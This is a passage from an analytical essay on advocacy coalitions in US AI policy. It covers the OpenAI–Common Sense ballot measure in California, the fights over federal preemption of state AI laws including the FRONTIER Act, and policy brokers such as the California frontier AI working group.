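On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they would support a single text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. As Common Sense Media (2026) describes it, the measure would have required companies to:

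- estimate users' ages and protect those under 18 from sexual content and material that promotes self-harm
- prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm
- stop targeting advertisements at children, and stop selling or sharing minors' data without parental consent
- assess risks every year and undergo independent audits, with the attorney general enforcing the rules

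According to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Common Sense had given up a ban on phones in schools and a right for families to sue AI companies, and OpenAI planned to contribute $10 million or more to the campaign. The organisations avoided an expensive contest by merging the measures.

Within weeks, the advocacy groups Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) wrote to lawmakers opposing the measure. They argued that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its focus on "severe harms" overlooked emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED told KQED that his first concern was that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying together. He also pointed out that if voters approved the measure, changing it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, as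 LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports.

Common Sense met its critics in February. The measure then went on hold and the partners turned to the legislature, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. But OpenAI kept its ballot committee. In March more than two dozen organisations, including Encode and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the company to dissolve the committee and withdraw the measure. Adam Billen of Encode called withdrawal "the main demand" in a Decrypt interview republished by MEXC. According to EPIC (2026), the organisations told OpenAI that a company with its record "does not get to write the rules", citing lawsuits from at least seven families over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT.

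On 26 March, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Steyer welcomed new bills from three legislators, who he said were "doing what the industry has refused to do". He and OpenAI had halted the ballot effort, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One of the bills, SB 1119, became law on 10 September with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

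### Which ties broke in California

OpenAI and Common Sense were partners who shared little more than secondary beliefs. They agreed on age checks, audits and parental controls, but they had taken opposite sides on AB 1064 a few months earlier, and Common Sense had accused the industry of capturing the governor. The framework implies that their alliance would fail once someone had to decide who should write the rules.

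Their joint campaign did end after the critics raised that question, but the two organisations did not then oppose each other, and both ended up supporting the legislature's approach. SB 1119 also restored harmed children's right to sue (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026), which the January agreement had left out. In August, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) listed seven requirements that OpenAI strongly supported, and the right to sue was not among them. The company had apparently decided that it could accept this provision, or that it was too late to stop it.

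By the criteria above, the tie between OpenAI and Common Sense lapsed rather than broke. They had abandoned the ballot measure, and the legislature achieved much of what the measure was meant to do. The case supports the prediction weakly at most, because hostile lawmakers, bad publicity or the chance of an easier victory in the legislature could have ended the campaign even if the partners had agreed on everything.

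Common Sense's 2025 alliance with Tech Oversight California and Encode did break, at least for a while. They had campaigned together for AB 1064, but a few months later Common Sense and its allies took opposing positions on the same ballot measure. The break also matters to catastrophic-risk advocates, because Encode links them to the child-safety groups.

This break can't count for or against the prediction, because nobody recorded what Common Sense believed about authority before January. The group's attack on the technology lobby in October suggests that it shared its allies' view that companies should not shape the rules. If it did, the framework predicts that the alliance would hold, and the break would count against the prediction. If Common Sense cared mainly about getting protections for children and would accept them from anyone, it was a secondary-only partner on this question,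 and the break would support the prediction. Steyer could also reply that he had not yielded on authority, since his organisation wrote the merged text.

The rival explanations are strong here. Bennett's complaint about being left out concerns trust and manners between allies as much as policy. His objection to the two-thirds rule is about tactics, and a group can oppose a ballot measure while wanting everything in it. The disagreement also faded quickly once Common Sense returned to the legislature, which fits a quarrel over method better than one over fundamental beliefs. By March the critics were addressing their demands to OpenAI, which made it easier for Common Sense to rejoin them. It isn't clear whether the former allies resumed planning together or just supported the same bills.

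Funding alone damaged other ties. After the ballot measure stalled, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. The invitations did not make clear that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Futurism calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* quotes one nonprofit leader who had "a very grimy feeling" on learning about the funding. Wikipedia reports that at least two groups withdrew, although the San Francisco Standard had described the priorities as "fairly uncontroversial". The groups' policy positions alone would not explain why they left.

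## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

The Californian dispute over children's chatbots lasted a few months and stayed within one state. The conflict over federal preemption began in the spring of 2025 and involves almost every kind of partner that catastrophic-risk advocates have, so it is the fullest available test of ties that rest on secondary beliefs. Preemption can set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more of AI companies than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. A moratorium goes further than a ceiling because it bars state laws without replacing them with federal ones.

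### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, organised a letter against it. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the digital rights group Access Now and an association of school superintendents. They wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the bill but were united against the moratorium.

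Some opponents also worked together to organise a letter from state lawmakers. The organisers named in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* include Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI. Organising a letter takes more joint effort than signing one, so these groups had an alliance that could later break.

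The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That November, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The AFL-CIO (2025) called it outrageous that technology companies were trying again so soon after the Senate vote, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published another labour letter against the plan.

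In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups strongly supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption. The groups reasoned that without meaningful AI laws, employees would have few violations to report and little reason to expect enforcement.

After Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy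 group EPIC argued that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House also pressured Republican legislators. In February it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

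### Why a moratorium unites groups that a bargain can divide

The moratorium threatened each partner's state laws and offered nothing in return. In a June 2025 letter, the AFL-CIO and other unions defended state action against workplace surveillance, firing by algorithm and wage manipulation. Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted states to be free to regulate frontier models. Each group could oppose the moratorium without supporting the other's laws.

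The moratorium's opponents shared more than a secondary belief, according to the three tests for a policy-core item. The moratorium covered almost every kind of AI law and would largely have left companies to set their own rules. The whistleblower coalition's refusal shows that at least some opponents would reject a measure they wanted if it included preemption.

The groups agreed that public authorities should make binding rules, but not necessarily that the states should make them. The unions called the states "our last line of defense" because Congress had failed to act. A union that reasons this way could accept federal control if Congress protected workers well.

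A bill that replaces state AI laws with federal safety rules could divide groups that all support binding public rules, because some would lose protections they value more than the ones they gain. Suppose Congress offered strict testing of frontier models in return for ending state laws on hiring software. A group focused on catastrophic risk would gain most of what it wants and lose little. A civil rights group would lose laws it had fought for, in exchange for protection against a danger it considers less urgent.

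### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which came close to such a bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while exempting laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

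*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the most detailed account of how someone concerned with catastrophic risk weighed this exchange. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed. Illinois lets AI companies pay their own auditors under vague standards, and he expects those auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules against conflicts of interest. He also thinks the federal government must build up expertise before the risks become acute.

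Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good. It would have blocked the stronger state laws he expects between 2027 and 2029, and he thought courts would probably interpret "development" broadly. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect imposed a rule on slaughterhouses that federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by regulating the sale of a chatbot if the company could comply only by retraining the model.

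The table compares the draft with the narrower bill that followed in July. The June entries rely mainly on Bullock's interpretation, and the July entries rely mainly on the sponsors' summary of the bill.

| State laws | Partners with most to lose | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Preempted for three years | Preempted with no end date |
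| California's rule on disclosing training data | Creators | Preempted for three years | Probably kept |
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | Civil rights groups | Almost certainly preempted for three years | Probably kept |
| Laws on children's chatbots | Child-safety groups | Uncertain | Kept |
| Rules on how employers use AI | Unions | Probably kept, unless compliance meant changing the model | Kept |

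The safety groups did not defend the June draft. ARI, which had already bought advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that the draft did not justify preempting state laws, which did far more for child safety and consumer protection, so his group was objecting partly on behalf of its partners.

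Two weeks later, more than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) names the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Common Cause and Public Citizen among the signatories. The groups conceded that the draft included some worthwhile provisions, such as transparency from the largest developers, but called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal", according to the copy published by Check My Ads. In an excerpt in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026), they also asked for a strong federal floor that states could build on.

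The teachers' and flight attendants' unions responded to the draft with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, also opposed the three-year freeze in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter mentions harms to children, workers, artists and consumers.

These opponents valued the federal rules differently. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the country would get a lot in return, but not enough. A better offer on frontier safety might therefore persuade him but not Haworth.

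### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which some reports call the Frontier AI Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as its original sponsors. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties increase with the developer's size. As Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

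- Every such developer would publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

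The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could challenge either order in court.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the existing frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, despite the word "new". States would keep their laws on minors, how people use AI and the states' own purchases of AI, along with laws that don't single out AI.

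The change at least partly won over some people concerned with catastrophic risk. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode says it is "meaningfully better" than the draft but still has important problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Alliance for a Better Future and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praised the bill. Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they are poor evidence of how widely people supported it.

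Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more critical in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the new system of federal auditors would take years to set up. It also found no way for whistleblowers to report violations. Its most basic complaint was that AI companies would decide whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks. This is a policy-core objection because it concerns who makes that decision.

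Industry argues for a single national standard because companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. At a panel on 1 December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the more concrete example of states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The complaint is much weaker for frontier safety, where the FRONTIER Act would displace transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois whose rules Bullock finds substantially identical.

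### The Senate talks and the letter of 16 September

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model's release, although the company could go to court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

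Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already raised concerns in public, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, with three demands they considered the minimum for a federal law:

1. The government, and not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
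2. Independent auditors must evaluate advanced models, and the audits must be mandatory.
3. Federal law must set a strong floor and leave states free to go further.

The government standards and the floor both concern who makes decisions, so the signatories agreed on more than policy instruments. The letter also describes advanced AI as a catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk to humanity. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed it, although their main work concerns democracy, consumer protection and corporate power. They may have accepted that description because they supported the letter's demands, but it is still a public statement about the nature of the problem.

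The table compares the signatories of the June and September letters. The June column relies on the convenor and the seven other signatories that Demand Progress named in its announcement. A group missing from that list could still be among the more than 130 that signed.

| Groups | June letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress (as Demand Progress Action in September), Common Cause, Public Citizen | Signed | Signed |
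| SEIU, Consumer Federation of America, Center for Biological Diversity, UltraViolet Action, Young People's Alliance | Signed | Did not sign |
| Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, ARI, Alliance for Secure AI, Secure AI Project, FAR.AI, Humans in Control | Not named | Signed |
| Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight Project, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies, Consumer Reports, Public Knowledge, Issue One, Economic Security Project Action, CommonDefense.us | Not named | Signed |
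| AFL-CIO, American Federation of Teachers, Alliance for a Better Future | Not named | Did not sign |

Only the groups in the first row are known to have signed both letters, and none of them is devoted to catastrophic risk. The groups most likely to have signed neither are in the last row. The AFL-CIO and the teachers' union had opposed the June draft in their own statements, so their position on it is clear even if they signed neither letter.

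No union signed the September letter, and neither did any organisation devoted mainly to civil rights. The missing signatures do not show that these partners had already left, because the signatories took the unions' side on preemption. A union that rejected the June draft had no reason to object to the letter's request for a federal floor. It may have had other reasons not to sign, because the text does not mention workers and concentrates on a danger that many unions do not treat as their concern. The organisers may also not have invited unions, or a union's leadership may have needed more time to approve the text.

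Other signatures suggest closer ties. The Future of Life Institute added its name to a letter in which 40 organisations had asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Joining a letter after its delivery takes little effort, so this too is weak evidence.

### Would safety groups accept preemption for strong frontier rules?

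The framework suggests the hypothesis that catastrophic-risk groups would accept narrow preemption in exchange for strong rules for frontier AI, because those rules serve their main aim, while labour and civil rights groups would refuse that trade.

Bullock gives the most direct evidence for the first half. He predicted that an "overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would support the June draft or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state frontier safety laws and replaced them with strong federal equivalents. Reactions to the July bill partly support his prediction. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which had opposed the June draft, also writes that lawmakers shouldn't let preemption derail federal oversight. But he asks Congress to set the issue aside, not to accept preemption, and he doubts industry's warnings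 about a patchwork of state laws.

The September letter counts against the first half. The Alliance for Secure AI and Encode signed it, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, less than two months after Knapp and Calvin had praised the FRONTIER Act. The signatories called a floor part of the minimum, but the July bill set a ceiling on frontier safety. Knapp and Calvin may have changed their minds after the summer's incidents with AI agents, which the letter mentions. They may also have praised the bill to encourage its sponsors while still hoping for better terms.

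A public letter is an opening position, and a group may accept less when a vote approaches. The signatories also told Congress not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", which leaves some doubt about how they would respond to stronger federal standards.

The unions' "hard no" and the whistleblower coalition's refusal support the second half of the hypothesis, but both concerned broad preemption. The July bill would leave in place most of the laws on surveillance and firing that unions were defending in 2025. Fiefia, who had signed the lawmakers' letter in June, told the December panel that states should keep authority over child safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks. If a critic of the June draft can accept that division of authority, some unions and civil rights groups might too. Bullock expected child-safety advocates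 to drop their opposition to the June draft on the same terms as the safety groups. Even the June signatories suggested their answer might change if Congress offered "far stronger protections than the state laws".

The hypothesis is also wrong about which groups would lose laws under narrow preemption. A clause limited to frontier safety would displace the laws that catastrophic-risk groups had won and leave most of their partners' laws in place. By accepting it, these groups would risk their own gains, and a union might have little reason to object. Broad preemption is the real test of loyalty, because a safety group could then gain federal rules on frontier models by giving up its partners' laws. In June, the two leading safety groups with positions on record refused to do so, although the federal rules on offer were also weaker than they wanted.

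A safety group may refuse for tactical reasons too. Bullock points out that a bill that overrides child-safety laws but offers their powerful supporters nothing makes little political sense. A group that stands by its partners may do so only because it needs their votes, and this motive would disappear once a bill could pass without them.

### The position in December 2026

The November elections gave Democrats a majority in both chambers of the next Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of her bill. Under the outline, states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but federal law would override weaker ones. This largely meets the demand for a floor in the September letter, although somebody would still have to decide whether a state law with tougher audits but looser reporting rules counts as more protective.

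Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but it had not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. At the panel, Fiefia still criticised a three-year limit on state laws, but that limit comes from the June draft. ARI objected that the July bill's preemption would never end.

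The allies have therefore stayed together against preemption without federal rules and against the June draft, but they have not faced a vote on preemption paired with federal rules that the safety groups consider adequate. The criteria for a break have not been met, because no pair of former allies in this dispute has taken opposed positions on the same text. Encode praised parts of the July bill, while Demand Progress rejected the June draft, a different proposal. The allies' shared resistance in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about the prediction, because each time the safety groups could defend their partners' laws without giving up adequate federal rules.

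A federal floor would spare them the choice, but Democrats may not be able to pass one alone. With 56 senators, they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and Trump would then have to sign it. Republicans could demand a broad ceiling in exchange for their votes. If they offered strict frontier testing in return, the Future of Life Institute and SEIU would have to take positions on the same bill. The framework predicts that a safety group would accept the offer if it shares only secondary beliefs with the unions, but would refuse if its policy core includes binding public rules for every kind of AI.

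## Brokers and expert forums between coalitions

Any federal AI law will need votes from people who disagree about its purpose, so someone must find terms that opposed groups can accept. In the framework, an actor who does this is a policy broker. The framework also predicts that opponents will learn from one another under certain conditions, especially in expert forums such as scientific panels. Unlike learning, brokering can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs.

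### How to identify a broker

A broker has ties to opposed coalitions and a record of proposing compromises, and both sides accept it in that role. Researchers can measure the ties with betweenness centrality, which counts how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose two coalitions have three members each, and every member knows all its allies but nobody on the other side. A seventh organisation knows all six. The six members form 15 pairs, and nine of those pairs contain members from opposite sides, who can reach each other only through the seventh organisation. Its score is therefore 9/15, or 60 per cent of the maximum.

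A high score doesn't make an actor a broker. The Future of Life Institute had ties to both Sanders and Bannon, who had no ties to each other, but it was recruiting both men for its own cause, and there is no sign that it tried to settle their disagreement over China. Encode connects catastrophic-risk groups with child-safety groups, but the two kinds of group are more often partners than opponents.

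The record of compromise should therefore include proposals made before anyone knew the outcome that neither side would have chosen. To check acceptance, an analyst can interview opponents separately and ask whose proposal made the settlement possible. Public thanks are weaker evidence because opponents give up nothing by offering them.

### Neutral brokers and brokers with a stake

Ingold and Varone (2012), in *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously*, looked for brokers in Swiss climate policy between 1990 and 2008. They drew on 50 interviews in 34 organisations and found two coalitions. Green groups, left-wing parties and the federal environment office wanted a tax on carbon dioxide. Industry, motorists' associations and right-wing parties wanted a "climate penny", a motor fuel charge that a private foundation would administer. The government eventually adopted both, applying the tax to heating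 fuels and the penny to motor fuels.

Ingold and Varone identify two brokers behind this mixture. The Federal Office of Energy suggested the mixture to the government, although the office preferred a general tax combined with tradable permits. The Christian Democrats, a centre-right party, supported it early and defended it in parliament. Members of both coalitions acknowledged these roles in interviews, and the minister responsible wrote a letter confirming the energy office's role.

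The environmental group WWF would have been identified instead if betweenness centrality were the only test. It scored 29.4 per cent after 2000, although the organisations it named as collaborators rarely confirmed the tie. The Christian Democrats scored 13.7 per cent and the energy office 6.1 per cent, barely above the average of 6. WWF fails the other two tests because it was a committed member of the green coalition.

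Both brokers stood to gain from a settlement. The energy office's main programme had lost 40 per cent of its budget, and the office wanted to take on new responsibilities and work more closely with a private energy agency. The Christian Democrats were split between the two instruments and wanted to show that they held the deciding votes. Sabatier had described brokers as actors who mainly want to keep conflict within limits. Ingold and Varone reply that an actor with weak beliefs and nothing to gain would have no reason to commit staff and expertise to other people's conflict.

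Sabatier saw brokers and advocates as lying on a continuum. For AI policy, it helps to record separately which outcome a broker prefers and what the broker would gain from any settlement, whatever its terms. An official whose agency would grow under any AI law can still be fair to both coalitions. Officials who want a particular law will find it harder to be fair. Congressional negotiators such as Obernolte and Trahan are in that position because they campaign for the compromise they wrote.

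Ingold and Varone expect brokers to have most influence where opponents can block each other and the devil shift makes each side fear that the other will do so. In Switzerland, either side could threaten a referendum or obstruct the law in a parliamentary committee. Ingold and Varone tested this on a single successful case and ask for studies of brokers who failed. Even that success was limited, since they describe the resulting climate penny as too weak to meet the emissions target. A broker can likewise end a conflict over AI with terms that everyone accepts but that do little to reduce the danger.

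### The California working group and SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of Berkeley's college of computing. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had 23 authors, mostly academics, so companies and campaigners could comment on the text but did not write it.

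The report called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says these recommendations clearly informed SB 53. The timing supports this. Wiener's first version of the bill, in early 2025, covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duty to publish safety plans in July, about three weeks after the final report, and Newsom signed the bill that September.

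| Demand in SB 1047 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Dropped |
| Safety measures in place before training begins | Dropped |
| Yearly audits by independent third parties | Dropped |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Dropped |
| Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Kept, with a longer deadline |
| Penalties tied to the cost of computing | Replaced by fines of up to $1 million |
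| Published safety plans | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept |
| Public computing cluster | Kept |

The account of what the legislature dropped comes mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* confirms that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models.

The largest reduction was in the fines. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of a model's computing cost. Because the law would have covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, that maximum would have been at least $10 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 also set the maximum at $10 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The final maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic would earn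 in about eleven minutes at the revenue it reported in May 2026. A fine this small comes close to leaving compliance up to companies, which is a policy-core matter.

Most of the other losses fit the framework's expectation that advocates give up secondary positions first. Audits, deadlines and pre-training procedures are policy instruments, and most of the sponsors treated the shutdown duty as one too. The sponsors kept a role for public authority, but it is narrower because the state requires companies to publish safety plans that the companies write themselves.

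Newsom changed his position most visibly, vetoing SB 1047 and then signing SB 53. He also had an interest in a mild law, since California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to StateScoop, and critics had warned that mandatory rules could drive development out of the state. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only guarded support, endorsed SB 53. In a statement quoted in *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*, the company said it had considered the lessons of the earlier bill. It still preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

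Li's case is less clear. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that she had opposed SB 1047, yet the group recommended policies much like those Newsom had vetoed. She may have changed her mind, or she may have favoured transparency all along and opposed the earlier bill because of legal liability, which the report did not seriously discuss. The same article says technology companies were still quietly resisting the weaker bill, so the report did not win over the whole industry.

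The working group meets some of the tests for a broker. A leader of the group had opposed the first bill, and its recommendations fell between the two sides' positions. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening it, but there is less evidence that opponents accepted it, since Anthropic had already shifted in favor of SB 1047 before the veto. Newsom fits the role better because he could block any bill, he wanted a law the industry could accept, and Wiener said the governor had worked with him to refine the text. The group probably mattered most because it showed Wiener what the governor was likely to sign.

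The safety advocates did not change their minds about audits either. The Secure AI Project accepted SB 53 without them and then backed the audit bill in Illinois, as one would expect if its acceptance of SB 53 had been a compromise.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), the AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that groups with different reasons should deliberately bargain in this way. They address scholars who worry about AI's present effects and scholars who worry about its long-term dangers. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a measure without agreeing on why. They recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. The best known of their examples is the Universal Declaration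 of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies accepted.

They suggest four areas for such agreements in AI policy:

- **Publication of research.** One group fears that criminals will misuse it or that it will harm vulnerable people, and the other fears the open development of very advanced systems.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already campaigned together for international rules.
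- **Public debate.** Disinformation damages elections now and could leave society less able to handle later dangers.
- **Personal autonomy.** One group objects to manipulation by companies and states, and the other fears that some future authority could fix its own values in place permanently.

Stix and Maas assume that a united community influences policymakers much more than several small ones do, citing historical examples. They suggest that a public quarrel between nanotechnologists in 2003 reduced that field's political influence. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for altering DNA, and a community of scientists helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The missile case is weak support for agreeing without shared reasons. Stix and Maas themselves say that those scientists agreed closely on policy goals and spread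 a common understanding of nuclear deterrence, so the group looks more like an advocacy coalition united by policy-core beliefs.

An incompletely theorized agreement might still last. Each side has its own reason for supporting the measure, so neither has to persuade the other. If the agreement becomes law, officials will enforce it even if its supporters stop talking to each other. Partners who expect to disagree about reasons also have less cause to feel betrayed when they do.

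The central prediction is that the alliance behind such an agreement should fail when a policy-core question comes up for decision. Suppose the two groups agree on protecting personal autonomy and win a law against manipulative AI, and the legislature then considers giving inspectors far-reaching powers over data centres to enforce a halt in frontier development. A group that joined because it feared state surveillance may fight a proposal that its partner considers essential. Stix and Maas anticipate something like this when they warn that the agreements could be "brittle", because nobody has worked out their limits.

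The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because an agreement can outlast the alliance that produced it. India and Pakistan both voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the text remained in place even after they fought wars against each other in 1965 and 1971. The framework predicts when partners will stop drafting and lobbying together, but what they have already won can survive the split. This kind of alliance is still a poor choice for a law that needs constant defence, such as one that a regulator must renew or fund every year.

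Stix and Maas call the agreements a "stopgap" and warn that partners who agree too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both to a better policy. They also warn that partners may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute. They propose tying each agreement to a specific measure. Partners could also tell each other in advance which later decisions would make them leave. This might prevent some agreements, but it would give researchers the earlier evidence they need to test the prediction.

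### When opponents learn from each other

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected learning between coalitions mainly under three conditions. The first is moderate conflict, in which both sides care enough to invest in research but neither feels its policy core is under attack. The second is tractable evidence, meaning accepted data and methods that can settle the question. The third is a forum prestigious enough to draw experts from both sides and run on professional norms, so that participants have to answer evidence with evidence. Ingold and Varone mention a hurting stalemate as a further condition.

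If opponents leave a forum closer together than they entered it, they may have learned something, but there are other explanations.

| What may have happened | How an observer could tell |
|---|---|
| Learning | The same people hold a different belief, can name the evidence that changed it, and keep it among their own allies |
| Bargaining | They accept new terms but return to the old demand when they have the votes |
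| Politeness | They praise the other side, while their private estimates and their lobbying stay the same |
| A change in who attends | The average position moves because people joined or left |

Participants' own accounts are a poor way to separate these. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after joint research with people who held rival theories. About 34 per cent said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said, in effect, "it's complicated". One replied that perhaps both sides had moved a little towards the middle, which might describe learning or might only be courtesy to a colleague. Estimates recorded before and after a debate are better evidence.

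### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

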